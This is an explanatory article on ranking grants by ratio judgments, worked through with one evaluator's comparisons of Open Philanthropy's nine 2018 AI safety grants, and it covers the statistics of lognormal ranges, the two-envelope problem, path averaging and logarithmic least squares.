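# Ranking grants by relative value when they share no common unit

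## Grants that share no unit, and what a relative judgment says

Relative-value elicitation is a method for comparing projects whose results have no common unit of measurement. An evaluator estimates how many times as valuable one project was as another, rather than how much good each one did. A calculation then turns a set of these estimates into a scale and a ranking. This is useful to grantmakers because they fund very different things from one budget.

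Nine grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are a good test case. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). In a 2022 experiment for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), Nuño Sempere had six researchers value the nine grants against one another (*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*). QURI is a nonprofit, started in 2019, that studies forecasting and epistemics, or roughly how people form and check beliefs, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. Sempere included the year's AI risk grants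 above $10,000, which ruled out small ones such as the $6,771 that Open Philanthropy gave Stanford for a workshop.

| Grant | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | about $1,245,000 over five years | PhD support for seven machine learning researchers |
| University of California, Berkeley | $1,145,000 over three years | Research on generative models for robustness and interpretability |
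| Ought | $525,000 | General support for a new nonprofit working on machine learning as an aid to deliberation |
| University of Oxford | $429,770 | Research on the global politics of advanced AI, led by Allan Dafoe |
| Wilson Center | $400,000 over two years | AI policy seminars in Washington |
| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | about $159,000 over two years | Scholarships for two AI researchers |
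| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $150,000 | Stipends and guidance for people moving into AI safety |
| Stanford University | $100,000 | Machine learning security research by Dan Boneh and Florian Tramer |
| AI Impacts | $100,000 over two years | Work on strategic questions about AI risk |

Sempere used $1,135,000 for the fellowship, the amount in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. The higher figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, where the funder calls it an estimate because future tuition costs and exchange rates were uncertain. The Oxford amount is converted from the £323,646 that Open Philanthropy recommended. Sempere's list of the grants has only eight entries and omits the scholarships, although Cohen and Krasheninnikov appear in his results. Open Philanthropy describes about $159,000 in scholarships in 2018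 for two AI researchers it does not name. The year and the number of recipients match, so this is very probably the ninth grant.

Most of the nine grants would do badly in a count of any single product. The Berkeley grant pays for PhD students and summer undergraduates, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*, so it is reasonable to count papers there. Papers would be a poor measure of the Ought grant, because Open Philanthropy expected few academic publications from it and regarded any as a bonus. Open Philanthropy explains that MIRI planned to help programmers leave their jobs and spend three to six months preparing for work on AI risk, so the product of that grant is the number of changed careers. Open Philanthropy hoped the Wilson Center seminars would inform policy discussions and help find and strengthen influential experts. AI Impacts intended to use its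 renewal grant from Open Philanthropy for strategic questions whose answers matter only if they change somebody's decision. One reason Open Philanthropy gave for the Stanford gift was that more money for machine learning security would nudge the field in a good direction.

An exchange rate between units, such as five papers to one changed career, is itself a relative judgment. It is based on less information than a direct comparison of the grants, because it covers the average paper and the average career when the evaluator could have looked at the actual ones.

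The nine grants share a goal, since all of them fall under Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. The natural common unit is the reduction in existential risk, the probability that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. Nobody can observe this reduction, because whether or not the catastrophe happens, the outcome can't show that a grant lowered its probability from 10% to 9.99%. An evaluator can estimate the reduction by multiplying guesses for each step in a causal path, but two quick estimates that Sempere made this way for the Oxford group differed by a factor of about six.

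Estimating the ratio of two grants' values avoids part of the problem. If two policy grants matter only in a world where governments have a say in how AI develops, the probability of that world cancels in the ratio. Much less cancels between a policy seminar and a theory project, because they work through different channels.

### What a ratio judgment means

A relative value, or ratio judgment, is a statement of how many times as valuable one item is as another. Sempere explains what the number means in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*. If someone values *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory, at 50 times *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's popular psychology book, they would be equally happy with one work as fundamental as the first or 50 books as valuable as the second. If the evaluator makes Kahneman's book the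 reference item, whose value is set to 1, the other work has a value of 50.

An ordering carries much less information than a ratio. "A is better than B" is true whether A is worth 1.1 times or 1,000 times as much as B. A funder choosing between one A and five Bs needs to know whether A is worth more than five times as much as B.

Scores out of ten usually don't give grants a common unit. Suppose an evaluator thinks three grants have relative values of 1, 10 and 500, and scores them 2, 5 and 9. Two grants like the middle one would total 10 points, more than the best grant's 9, even though their combined value is 20 and the best grant's is 500. Much of the trouble comes from capping scores at ten. Another evaluator with the same opinions might also have scored the grants differently, for example 1, 2 and 10.

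Ratios also require a true zero. Twenty kilograms is twice ten kilograms, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. For the 2018 grants, Sempere meant zero to be "no further effect on the world", and he did not intend evaluators to subtract what the money could have done elsewhere. He concedes that he was not very explicit about this. The choice of zero can change the ratio a lot. If two grants of equal size are worth 12 and 3 measured from no effect, their ratio is 4. If an evaluator instead subtracts the value of the money's next best use, estimated at 2, the grants are worth 10 and 1, and the ratio is 10. If that estimate is 4, the second grant is worth −1, and the first can no longer be described as some number of times as valuable as the second.

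Evaluators are rarely sure of a single number, so QURI's later tools accept a range. "A is 1 to 10 times as valuable as B" is a 90% interval, meaning the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the true ratio lies between 1 and 10. The software treats the range as a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve), with 5% of the probability below 1 and 5% above 10. This range spans one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. A range of 0.1 to 10 spans two orders of magnitude, and an evaluator who gives it does not claim to know which grant is better.

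The middle of such a range on a logarithmic scale is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of two numbers, the cube root of the product of three, and so on. The geometric mean of 1 and 10 is about 3.16, while the ordinary average is 5.5. The geometric mean gives consistent answers whether A is compared with B or B with A. If A is worth 1 to 10 times as much as B, then B is worth 0.1 to 1 times as much as A. The geometric mean of this second range is about 0.316, the reciprocal of 3.16. Its ordinary average is 0.55, which would make A only about 1.8 times as valuable as B, rather than 5.5 times.

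### From Thurstone to QURI

Psychologists built scales from comparisons long before anyone tried it on grants. In 1927, L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, which infers the distance between two things from how often people disagree about which is greater. If 95 people in 100 put A above B, the two lie further apart than if 55 do. Economists who build on Daniel McFadden's 1973 work also start from simple choices. These choices are easy to make, but they reveal little about how much more valuable one thing is than another. With a ratio question, which statisticians also call a graded comparison, people estimate that directly, which is harder.

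In 2021 Sempere put ratio questions into a small web application, the Utility Function Extractor. Users saw pairs of items and estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The application turned their answers into a utility function, here a list with a number for each item. Sempere originally built it to become less confused about the value of research. Its default questions covered GiveWell's moral weights, the relative values of outcomes such as saving a life or doubling someone's consumption.

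Sempere admits that comparing everything with one fixed item would have been simpler, but he preferred pairs because they expose an evaluator's contradictions. Suppose an evaluator judges A to be worth 2 times B and B to be worth 10 times C, which implies that A is worth 20 times C. Asked directly, the evaluator says 100 times. These answers lack consistency, the property that chained ratios agree with direct ones, but they still place A clearly ahead of B and B ahead of C. The evaluator can revise one of the three answers or accept that A is worth 20 to 100 times as much as C. The 2021 version accepted only single numbers and assumed that every item did some good. Squiggle, QURI's language for writing probability distributions, let Sempere use ranges in the grant experiment.

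There was also a practical motive. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, pointed out that people already hand out money according to how valuable projects seem to them. He reckoned that the six researchers he surveyed would influence several million dollars of grants, partly as advisers to funds.

### What counts as the value of a grant

Sempere asked for "relative ex-post counterfactual values" for the 2018 grants. Two evaluators who interpret that phrase differently can disagree by a large factor even if they agree on the facts.

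Ex post value is value judged after the results are in, while ex ante value is what one could have expected at the time of the decision. A grant with a one in ten chance of being worth 100, and otherwise worth nothing, has an ex ante value of 10, but its ex post value is either 100 or 0. The ex ante figure is fairer for assessing a grantmaker's judgment, but Sempere considered it more complicated to estimate after the event and open to hindsight bias. Some results were known by 2022. The Wilson Center, for example, had received further support in February 2020 and then another $496,540 from Open Philanthropy for more seminars.

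Most of these grants' effect on AI risk was still in the future, so even an ex post judgment was partly a forecast. Sempere does not remember making clear whether evaluators should estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value. For a grant with a one in ten chance of being worth 100 and otherwise worth nothing, an estimate of the actual value has to cover everything from 0 to 100, while an estimate of the expected value can be a narrow range around 10.

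A grant's counterfactual value is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. When two funders support the same project, the counterfactual values of their grants may not add up to the project's value. For example, suppose a project is worth 100. If it needs both grants to happen, each grant has a counterfactual value of 100, and the total is 200. If either grant alone would have been enough, each has a counterfactual value of 0.

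The Shapley value divides credit among funders so that their shares add up to the total. Each funder's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the funders could have joined. Suppose a project worth 100 has two funders. If it needs both, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 100, so each averages 50. If one is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds 0, so each still averages 50.

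Ought is a real case with two funders. Open Philanthropy intended its money to work in combination with a grant from Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, so the case presumably fell between the two extremes. If Open Philanthropy's grant alone would have produced 60, Christiano's alone 30 and both together 100, the counterfactual values are 70 and 40, and the Shapley values are 65 and 35. The choice of measure changes the ratios between grants. Either grant to the project that needed both is worth twice as much as a sole funder's grant worth 50 by counterfactual value, but the same by Shapley value. Sempere chose counterfactual value because he finds estimating Shapley values "a headache". With ten funders, an evaluator would have to guess what the project would have achieved under each of 1,024 combinations.

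A grant can also be worth far less than the project it pays for. Six of the seven 2018 fellows were already doing doctorates when Open Philanthropy announced the awards, and it had picked the class from more than 180 applicants. Suppose one fellow's research is worth 100, and there was a 95% chance the university would have paid for the same degree anyway. The grant is then worth 5 in expectation. Suppose a programmer on a MIRI stipend does work worth 20, with an 80% chance that none of it would have happened otherwise. That grant is worth 16 in expectation, about three times as much as the fellow's grant, even though the fellow's research is worth five times as much as the programmer's work.

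The 5 may be too low. Sempere notes that such a grant can still give the funder influence or help start a field, and Open Philanthropy wanted the fellowship to create a community, with gatherings once or twice a year. The university's money would have gone to somebody else, and an evaluator could in principle add the value of that person's work.

Cost is easy to account for because the amounts are known, so Sempere asked for total value and left the division by cost for afterwards. If an evaluator judges the fellowship to be worth 5 to 50 times as much as the Stanford gift, it is worth only 0.4 to 4 times as much per dollar, because it cost 12.45 times as much. It could therefore be either the better or the worse grant per dollar. With the older cost figure of $1,135,000 the range would be 0.44 to 4.4, so the revision hardly matters here. A misunderstanding would matter more, because if the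 evaluator was already thinking in value per dollar, the analyst would divide by cost a second time.

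## Turning a range into a single number

A ranking needs one number for each comparison, so software has to summarise the evaluator's range, usually with the median or the mean. The choice between them can change which of two grants ranks higher.

For a range "a to b" read as a lognormal distribution, the formulas are:

- median = √(ab)
- σ = ln(b/a) / 3.29
- mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Half of the probability lies on each side of the median, which here equals the geometric mean of the two ends. σ is the standard deviation of the ratio's natural logarithm, so it measures how wide the range is. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide because a normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre.

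For "1 to 10", the median is 3.16, σ is 0.70 and the mean is 4.04. The mean is higher because the range extends much further above the median than below it. The gap grows quickly as the range widens. The mean is 1.28 times the median for a range of one order of magnitude, 2.66 times for two, 9.07 times for three and about 50 times for four.

### Mean against median in one evaluator's answers

Sempere's app stored the mean. A public file included with his code in *feat: Add utility tools* contains one participant's 20 comparisons of the nine 2018 grants. Each entry has two grants, a range, the number the app stored and a short written reason. The table shows five entries, with the median and mean recomputed from the formulas above.

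| Comparison | Range | Median | Mean | Number stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought relative to MIRI | 0.1 to 5 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Scholarships relative to Oxford | 0.01 to 10 | 0.32 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Berkeley relative to Wilson Center | 0.1 to 10 | 1.00 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Fellowship relative to Wilson Center | 100 to 1000 | 316 | 404 | 404 |
| Fellowship relative to Ought | 1/(0.001 to 0.01) | 316 | 404 | 248 |

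The evaluator gave the first answer because they valued MIRI's potential new hire more than Ought's research. The median of 0.71 is consistent with this, and the range implies a 61% chance that the MIRI grant was better. The app still ranked Ought above MIRI because the mean is 1.43.

The second entry determines which grant comes first overall. The range implies a 71% chance that the Oxford grant was worth more than the scholarships, and by the median it was worth about three times as much. But by the mean, the scholarships were worth 2.87 times as much as the Oxford grant, so the app ranked them first. The written reason doesn't settle which was worth more, because the evaluator thought Cohen's work would be harder to replace but also that the Oxford group was doing more work.

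About two thirds of the mean of 2.87 comes from the 5% of probability above 10. The evaluator had indicated only that ratios that high were unlikely, and the lognormal curve determined how that 5% was spread. If the software cut the distribution off at 10, the mean would drop to 0.98 and the Oxford grant would come out slightly ahead.

A range can also favour one grant when the evaluator has no preference. For Berkeley and the Wilson Center, the evaluator entered "0.1 to 10" and wrote that the two looked similar in value from the outside. The app recorded Berkeley as worth 2.66 times as much. If the app had shown the grants in the opposite order, the same answer would have made the Wilson Center seminars worth 2.66 times as much.

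The last two rows describe the same distribution. The evaluator evidently gave the last answer in reverse, with Ought worth 0.001 to 0.01 times as much as the fellowship. The app took the mean of that range, 0.00404, and stored its reciprocal, 248, although the mean of the equivalent range, 100 to 1,000, is 404. The stored number is below the median of its range in all five entries given in reverse, and above it in the other 15.

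This makes Ought look about 1.6 times as valuable as the Wilson Center seminars, since the fellowship is 248 times as valuable as Ought and 404 times as valuable as the seminars. When the evaluator compared Ought and the Wilson Center directly in the app, they entered "0.1 to 10" and gave "Unclear" as the reason. The medians of the three answers are consistent, at 316 for each comparison with the fellowship and 1 for the direct comparison.

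The mean is a better choice than the median for a funder that wants to do the most good on average, because it counts unlikely successes. A grant with a one in ten chance of being worth 100, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of 10 but a median of 0. Ranking by the median would place it below a grant that is certain to be worth 1.

Participants in the experiment gave means before their group discussion and medians after it, which Sempere calls a methodological accident. He adds that the means of very wide distributions are counterintuitive, and he doubts that participants always gave the matter much thought. Some of the change between the two rounds could therefore come from the switch to medians rather than from changes of opinion.

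### The two-envelope problem

Taking the mean of a ratio gives inconsistent results when the comparison is reversed. Unless the ratio is certain, the mean of A/B is larger than the reciprocal of the mean of B/A. Suppose an evaluator thinks A is equally likely to be worth 10 times or 0.1 times as much as B. The mean of A/B is (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05. The mean of B/A is also 5.05, so each grant appears to be worth about five times as much as the other.

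Philosophers call this the two-envelope problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other envelope contains either double or half your amount, which averages 1.25 times as much, so it seems that you should swap. After you swap, you could use the same argument to justify swapping back.

Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, accepts 1.25 as a correct average of the ratio. The mistake is to choose based on that average. The decision should depend on the ratio of the expected values, E[A]/E[B], which comes from averaging each value first and then dividing.

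Those expected values require information that the ratio doesn't contain. All three cases below fit the statement that A is equally likely to be worth 10 times or 0.1 times as much as B.

| Case | First possibility | Second possibility | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values uncertain | A = 10, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Only A uncertain | A = 10, B = 1 | A = 0.1, B = 1 | 5.05 | 1 |
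| Only B uncertain | A = 1, B = 0.1 | A = 1, B = 10 | 1 | 5.05 |

Grants A and B are equally good in the first case, A is better in the second, and B is better in the third. An evaluator who states only the ratio hasn't told the funder which case applies.

The same thing happens with ranges. If the values of both grants are lognormal (and so are the ratios between them), then

E[A]/E[B] = median of A/B × exp((σ_A² − σ_B²)/2),

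where σ_A and σ_B measure the uncertainty about each grant's own value. For Ought and MIRI, the answer is 1.43 if all the uncertainty is about Ought. If it is all about MIRI, the answer is 0.35. If the evaluator is equally unsure about both, it is 0.71, the median. By using the mean, the app in effect treated one grant's value as known, and which one depended on the direction of the comparison. The median is a better default for two grants that are about equally uncertain. It would undervalue a highly speculative theory project compared with a scholarship whose results are easy to see.

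#### Shares and reference items

One remedy is to express each value as a share of the total, A/(A + B). Ackermans shows that this gives the right answer for the envelopes, because the expected total is the same whichever envelope has more money. In the table, A's share is either 10/11 or 1/11, so it averages 50% in all three cases. That average is correct only in the first case, where the total is 11 either way. In the second, the total is either 11 or 1.1, and A's expected value is five times B's even though their average shares are equal. Averaging an evaluator's shares of 100 points has the same weakness.

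Another remedy is to fix one item's value and measure everything else against it. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* defends this approach for comparisons between humans and other animals. It takes up an example from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, in which a chicken's interests have a 50% chance of counting for 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance of counting for nothing. With the human as the fixed unit, a chicken counts for 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. With the chicken as the fixed unit, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so humans take priority almost regardless of how many of each could be helped.

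The essay's case for the human unit is that people know from their own experience what suffering is like, but are unsure how far other animals have something similar. Evaluators don't know any grant in this direct way. The nearest equivalent is a grant whose results they know well, which is a reason to choose the reference item with some care.

A fixed reference item stops the contradiction between directions, but the ranking can still be wrong if the reference item's own value is uncertain. Suppose the reference grant is worth either 1 or 10, with equal chance. Grant A is worth 10 in both cases. Grant C is worth 2 when the reference is worth 1, and 40 when the reference is worth 10. A's average ratio to the reference is 5.5 and C's is 3, but their expected values are 10 and 21, so C is the better grant. Averaging the ratios gives too much weight to the case where the reference grant is worth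 only 1. Ackermans shows that it is sufficient, for avoiding this error, that the unit has the same expected value in each of the possibilities the evaluator is considering.

*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* also proposes repeating the calculation with each reference point when several are plausible, such as a particular pain and a particular unmet preference. An analyst can easily do the same with grants by changing the reference item and checking whether the order changes.

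#### When the uncertainty is moral

These remedies assume that the evaluator has one scale of value and is unsure about the facts. The essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that the problem has no solution when the evaluator is also unsure which scale is right. It compares helping one human with helping two elephants. If the human's happiness is known to be 1, and the elephants' combined happiness is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the elephants' expected happiness is 1.25, so helping them ranks higher.

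Now suppose we are unsure which of two moral views is right, one that values the elephants at half the human and one that values them at double. Multiplying the first view's numbers by 1,000 changes none of the choices it recommends, but the averages become 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants, so the human comes first. Nothing determines the correct multiplier, so the essay favors a "moral parliament", in which the views bargain over how to divide the resources. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* is more optimistic. It argues that many disagreements about animals that seem moral are really about the nature of the same familiar experiences.

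Most of the uncertainty about the nine AI grants is factual, such as whether a fellow would have done the same research anyway. Comparing one of them with a grant for farm animals would add uncertainty about moral weights, and the choice of unit could then determine the result.

### Grants that may do nothing or do harm

Some grants could have negative value. For example, an AI safety project would be harmful overall if it sped up dangerous systems more than it helped people control them. Participants in the 2018 grants experiment disagreed about how concerning this was. One participant's interval for one grant ran from −16 to 54, on a scale where the grants' values add up to 100.

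A lognormal distribution can't represent that answer, because it covers only positive numbers. According to Squiggle's *Dist* reference page, the "to" notation accepts no values of 0 or less. If the reference item might be worth exactly zero, the average ratio to it is infinite or undefined.

Ratios between harmful grants are easy to misread. If two grants are worth −6 and −3, dividing the first value by the second gives 2, which could be read as "twice as valuable" even though the first grant does twice the harm.

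The geometric mean is unsuitable when some estimates are zero or negative. If one estimate is zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other estimates are. For −2 and 8, it would be the square root of −16, which isn't a real number. For −2 and −8, it is the square root of 16, or 4, so two estimates that a grant did harm average out to a benefit. Sempere used the geometric mean to combine estimates without considering that some might be negative. He reports that this "wrought havoc" on the results, especially when a grant had both positive and negative estimates.

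An evaluator can avoid the problem by describing the good and bad outcomes separately. Squiggle's mixture function combines several distributions, each with its own probability. For example, a grant might have an 80% chance of being worth 1 to 10 times the reference item and a 20% chance of doing 0.5 to 5 units of harm. The means of these two distributions are 4.04 and 2.02, so the expected value is 0.8 × 4.04 − 0.2 × 2.02, or about 2.8. The evaluator can include a chance of no effect in the same way.

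Another option is to shift the scale. Analytica's *Log-normal distribution*, a help page for modelling software, describes an offset that lets a lognormal distribution cover negative numbers. The program adds a constant large enough to make every value positive. The analyst has to subtract that constant before calculating ratios, because ratios depend on where zero is.

Both fixes work best with a reference item that is almost certainly positive. Other grants can then be worth 5, 0 or −2 times as much, and the analyst can take the arithmetic mean of those numbers. Unlike the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean can be dominated by a single enormous estimate, which matters more when averaging across people.

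A better formula can't make the judgment itself easier. One participant thought the estimates were especially poor for items whose value could be negative. The participant had tried simple calculations in Squiggle that clearly weren't very accurate, and suggested that a tool for drawing the distribution with a mouse might work better.

### Whether to ask for a range at all

In a comment on Sempere's post about the experiment, one reader argued that he should have asked only for point estimates of each grant's expected value. The reader said that distributions made the process slower for participants and the results harder to analyse and interpret. The reader had mostly looked at the point estimates, except in the part of the post showing that participants' two sets of intervals often did not overlap.

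The reader's deeper objection was that the distributions had no clear meaning. These grants are valuable largely because they change the probability of a catastrophe, so a distribution of values is a distribution over a probability. Suppose an evaluator thinks a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of being relevant. They could multiply their whole range by 0.2 or enter a wide distribution with most of its probability near zero. Two evaluators with identical beliefs could therefore give very different ranges.

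The reply was that either answer can be right, depending on what the analyst wants to know. A mixture represents the possible outcomes, and its mean is the expected value. If the research would be worth 1 to 10 times the reference item when relevant, the mixture has a median of 0 and a mean of 0.81. This is a fair reply to the objection, but the analyst has to choose one answer and tell the participants which.

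According to the same reply, distributions can reveal disagreements that point estimates would hide, and they let a funder test how sensitive a conclusion is to each input. They can also be used to calculate the value of information, meaning how much better a decision would be if the funder learned more first. Sometimes they change the conclusion. The reply's caveats were that distributions take time to learn and that point estimates might have been better for this analysis.

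Some evidence suggests that the added complexity caused errors. A reader noticed that the combined interval for the fellowship had a lower end of −73, although no participant's own lower end was below −2.4. One participant's interval for the same grant was "250 to 320", which didn't contain their own median of 35 and couldn't fit on a scale with a total of 100. Another participant admitted having little intuition for how several lognormal distributions would compare after aggregation. Their point estimates didn't match their ranges very well, and they suspected the lognormal's long upper tail was the reason.

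If the evaluator who made the 20 comparisons had given point estimates, Ought would not have been ranked above MIRI, contrary to the reason they gave. But point estimates would also have hidden how unsure that evaluator was about the top two grants. Asking for both a range and a separate best estimate of E[A]/E[B] would show the uncertainty without letting the tail of a curve determine which grant ranks higher, though it would take more of the evaluator's time.

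The critic of distributions also proposed a use for them that avoids the ambiguity. Before making a grant, a funder could ask people to give a distribution for the point estimate they expect to make once the results are in. The distribution then describes a definite future number, and the funder can use it to calculate the value of information. Someone replied that the later answer could also be a distribution, scored by how much it differs from the earlier one using a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence.

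## From pairwise judgments to one scale

An evaluator who compares grants in pairs usually makes more comparisons than there are grants, and the answers are rarely fully consistent. If r_AB is the stated ratio of A's value to B's, consistency requires that r_AC = r_AB × r_BC for any three grants. When this holds, all the answers fit one scale, and n − 1 of them are enough to reconstruct the relative values of n grants. Otherwise, the analyst needs a rule for settling the contradictions.

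One evaluator's 20 comparisons of the 2018 grants contain many contradictions. If we take the median of each range, the evaluator judged the Oxford grant to be worth 45 times as much as the AI Impacts grant, but their other answers imply quite different ratios.

| Route from AI Impacts to Oxford | Calculation | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Through Ought | 316 / 100 | 3.2 |
| Through the scholarships | 2.24 / 0.316 | 7.1 |
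| Direct answer | | 45 |
| Through the fellowship | 14.1 × 31.6 | 447 |

The evaluator's uncertainty doesn't explain the gap between the last two rows. The direct answer was 20 to 100. The two comparisons through the fellowship were 10 to 20 and 20 to 50, and even their lower ends multiply to 200.

Most of the inconsistency comes from large ratios. The file has five sets of three grants in which both steps of a chain are at least tenfold. In all five, the direct answer is 4.5 to 32 times smaller than the product of the steps. In the worst case, the evaluator valued the fellowship at 316 times Ought and Oxford at 32 times the fellowship, which makes Oxford worth 10,000 times as much as Ought, but the direct answer was 316. None of the 20 ranges extends above 1,000, so the evaluator may have treated that as the largest sensible answer.

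The same pattern appears in other people's answers. In Sempere's example with research documents, steps of 50 and 100 imply a ratio of about 5,000, but the direct answer is about 1,000. In his survey of six researchers, one chain multiplied to 400, while the researcher's direct answer was 33. These examples don't show which answers are wrong, because people could be understating the large ratios or overstating the smaller ones.

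### How QURI's app builds a scale

Nine grants form 36 pairs, and this evaluator compared 20 of them. The app chose the pairs using merge sort, a standard algorithm for putting a list in order. Merge sort splits the list in half repeatedly until every piece has one item, then merges the pieces two at a time by repeatedly comparing the lowest remaining item in each.

Here the app used five comparisons to order one group of four grants (Ought, AI Impacts, Oxford and the scholarships) and eight to order the other five. Merging the two groups took seven more. The app first compared Ought with Stanford, the Wilson Center, Berkeley and MIRI in turn, and all four ranked below it. It then compared the fellowship with Ought, AI Impacts and Oxford, and placed it just below Oxford. Oxford and the scholarships took the top two places without further comparisons.

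Merge sort skips any pair whose order already follows from earlier answers, so the answers can't form a cycle in which an evaluator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The app always produces an order, but it can't reveal whether the evaluator's preferences are circular. It also never repeats a close comparison. The scholarships came first after only two comparisons, while the fellowship took part in seven. Sempere (2022) notes in *Utility Tools* that the algorithm depends on the initial order of the list, so a different starting order could have led to different questions.

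#### Averaging over paths

To turn the ranking into values, Sempere chose a reference item and found every monotonic path from it to each other item, meaning a chain of comparisons that only goes up the ranking or only goes down. He multiplied the ratios along each path and took the geometric mean of the results. In his example, three paths put B at 60, 20 and 25 times the value of the reference item, so its final value is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

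The app's ranking has two monotonic paths from AI Impacts to Oxford, one direct and one through the fellowship. The geometric mean of their ratios, using medians, is 141. The other two routes, which have the lowest ratios (3.2 and 7.1), don't count because one goes through Ought, which ranks below both grants, and the other goes through the scholarships, which rank above both. When an evaluator understates large ratios, counting only monotonic paths tends to stretch the scale.

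The result also depends on how the ranking orders items of similar value. By the medians, Oxford should rank above the scholarships. If it did, the route through the scholarships would also be monotonic, and the average would fall from 141 to 52.

Path averaging can also give a direct answer little weight. There are four monotonic paths from Ought to Oxford, with products of 316, 4,472, 10,000 and 44,721. Their geometric mean is about 5,000, or 16 times the direct answer of 316. The direct comparison affects only one of the four paths, while the comparison between the fellowship and Oxford affects two.

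Finding all the paths takes a lot of computing. Sempere (2021) noted that an early version of the search was too computationally demanding and tended to fail with "too much recursion" errors. In the output he published in June 2022, the program used 5,243 paths to value a single grant, the scholarships, and took about 5,550 seconds, or just over an hour and a half.

The program should have excluded most of those paths. It measured the scholarships against each of the other eight grants, and by Sempere's definition only 82 monotonic paths lead from those grants to the scholarships. The program used an outdated position after each step up the ranking, so a path could go back down. Sempere recorded a fix for an "aggregation bug" four days after he published the output, but the log entry doesn't identify the bug.

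In the same output, the scholarships had a mean value of 1.48 million and a 90% interval of 8.4 to 330,071. A mean can lie above its 90% interval when a small chance of enormous values dominates it. Here the program had pooled the distributions from all the paths, including long chains of wide ranges with very long upper tails. It had also mixed ratios to the best grants with ratios to the worst, which widened the interval further.

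Sempere offers a faster alternative, which is to combine the mean of each path rather than its whole distribution.

### Logarithmic least squares

Logarithmic least squares finds the scale whose ratios lie closest to the stated ones, without listing any paths. Write v_i for the value of grant i, x_i for ln v_i, and y_ij for the logarithm of the stated ratio of i to j. Consistent answers would satisfy x_i − x_j = y_ij for every pair. With inconsistent answers, the method chooses the x values that minimise

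Σ (x_i − x_j − y_ij)²,

where the sum covers each pair the evaluator compared. Logarithms make the errors symmetric, so stating 20 when the fitted ratio is 10 counts the same as stating 5.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each x_i is zero, which gives one equation per grant:

Σ_j (x_i − x_j − y_ij) = 0.

In words, the errors in each grant's comparisons cancel out. The equations determine only the differences between the x values, so we can require the x values to sum to zero and rescale afterwards to give the reference item a value of 1.

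The solution is especially simple when the evaluator has compared all the pairs. The sum of x_i − x_j over the other n − 1 grants is (n − 1)x_i minus the sum of the other x values. Since all the x values sum to zero, the others sum to −x_i, and the total is n × x_i. Therefore

x_i = (1/n) Σ_j y_ij, or v_i = (product of r_ij over all j)^(1/n),

where the product includes the grant's ratio to itself, which is 1. Each value is the geometric mean of one row in a table of ratios.

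#### Five grants with all ten pairs

The 20 comparisons include all ten pairs among five of the grants. Each cell below is the median ratio of the row grant's value to the column grant's.

| | Stanford | Berkeley | Wilson | Ought | Fellowship | Geometric mean | Value, Stanford = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1 | 0.141 | 0.316 | 0.141 | 0.00158 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Berkeley | 7.07 | 1 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.00316 | 0.372 | 3.7 |
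| Wilson | 3.16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00316 | 0.398 | 4.0 |
| Ought | 7.07 | 3.16 | 1 | 1 | 0.00316 | 0.589 | 5.9 |
| Fellowship | 632 | 316 | 316 | 316 | 1 | 115 | 1,149 |

Comparing the stated ratios with the fitted ones shows where the answers conflict.

| Comparison | Stated ratio | Fitted ratio | Stated / fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to Berkeley | 3.16 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Berkeley to Stanford | 7.07 | 3.72 | 1.90 |
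| Fellowship to Ought | 316 | 195 | 1.62 |
| Ought to Stanford | 7.07 | 5.89 | 1.20 |
| Fellowship to Wilson | 316 | 289 | 1.10 |
| Berkeley to Wilson | 1 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Fellowship to Berkeley | 316 | 309 | 1.02 |
| Wilson to Stanford | 3.16 | 3.98 | 0.79 |
| Ought to Wilson | 1 | 1.48 | 0.68 |
| Fellowship to Stanford | 632 | 1,149 | 0.55 |

The evaluator judged the fellowship to be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as each of Ought, Berkeley and the Wilson Center. But the evaluator also judged Ought to be about three times as valuable as Berkeley, so at least one of these answers must be wrong. The evaluator seems to have used "100 to 1,000" as a stock answer for "far better". The fellowship's fitted ratio to Stanford is above the evaluator's range of 400 to 1,000, which also suggests that the evaluator's largest ratios are too small to fit the rest.

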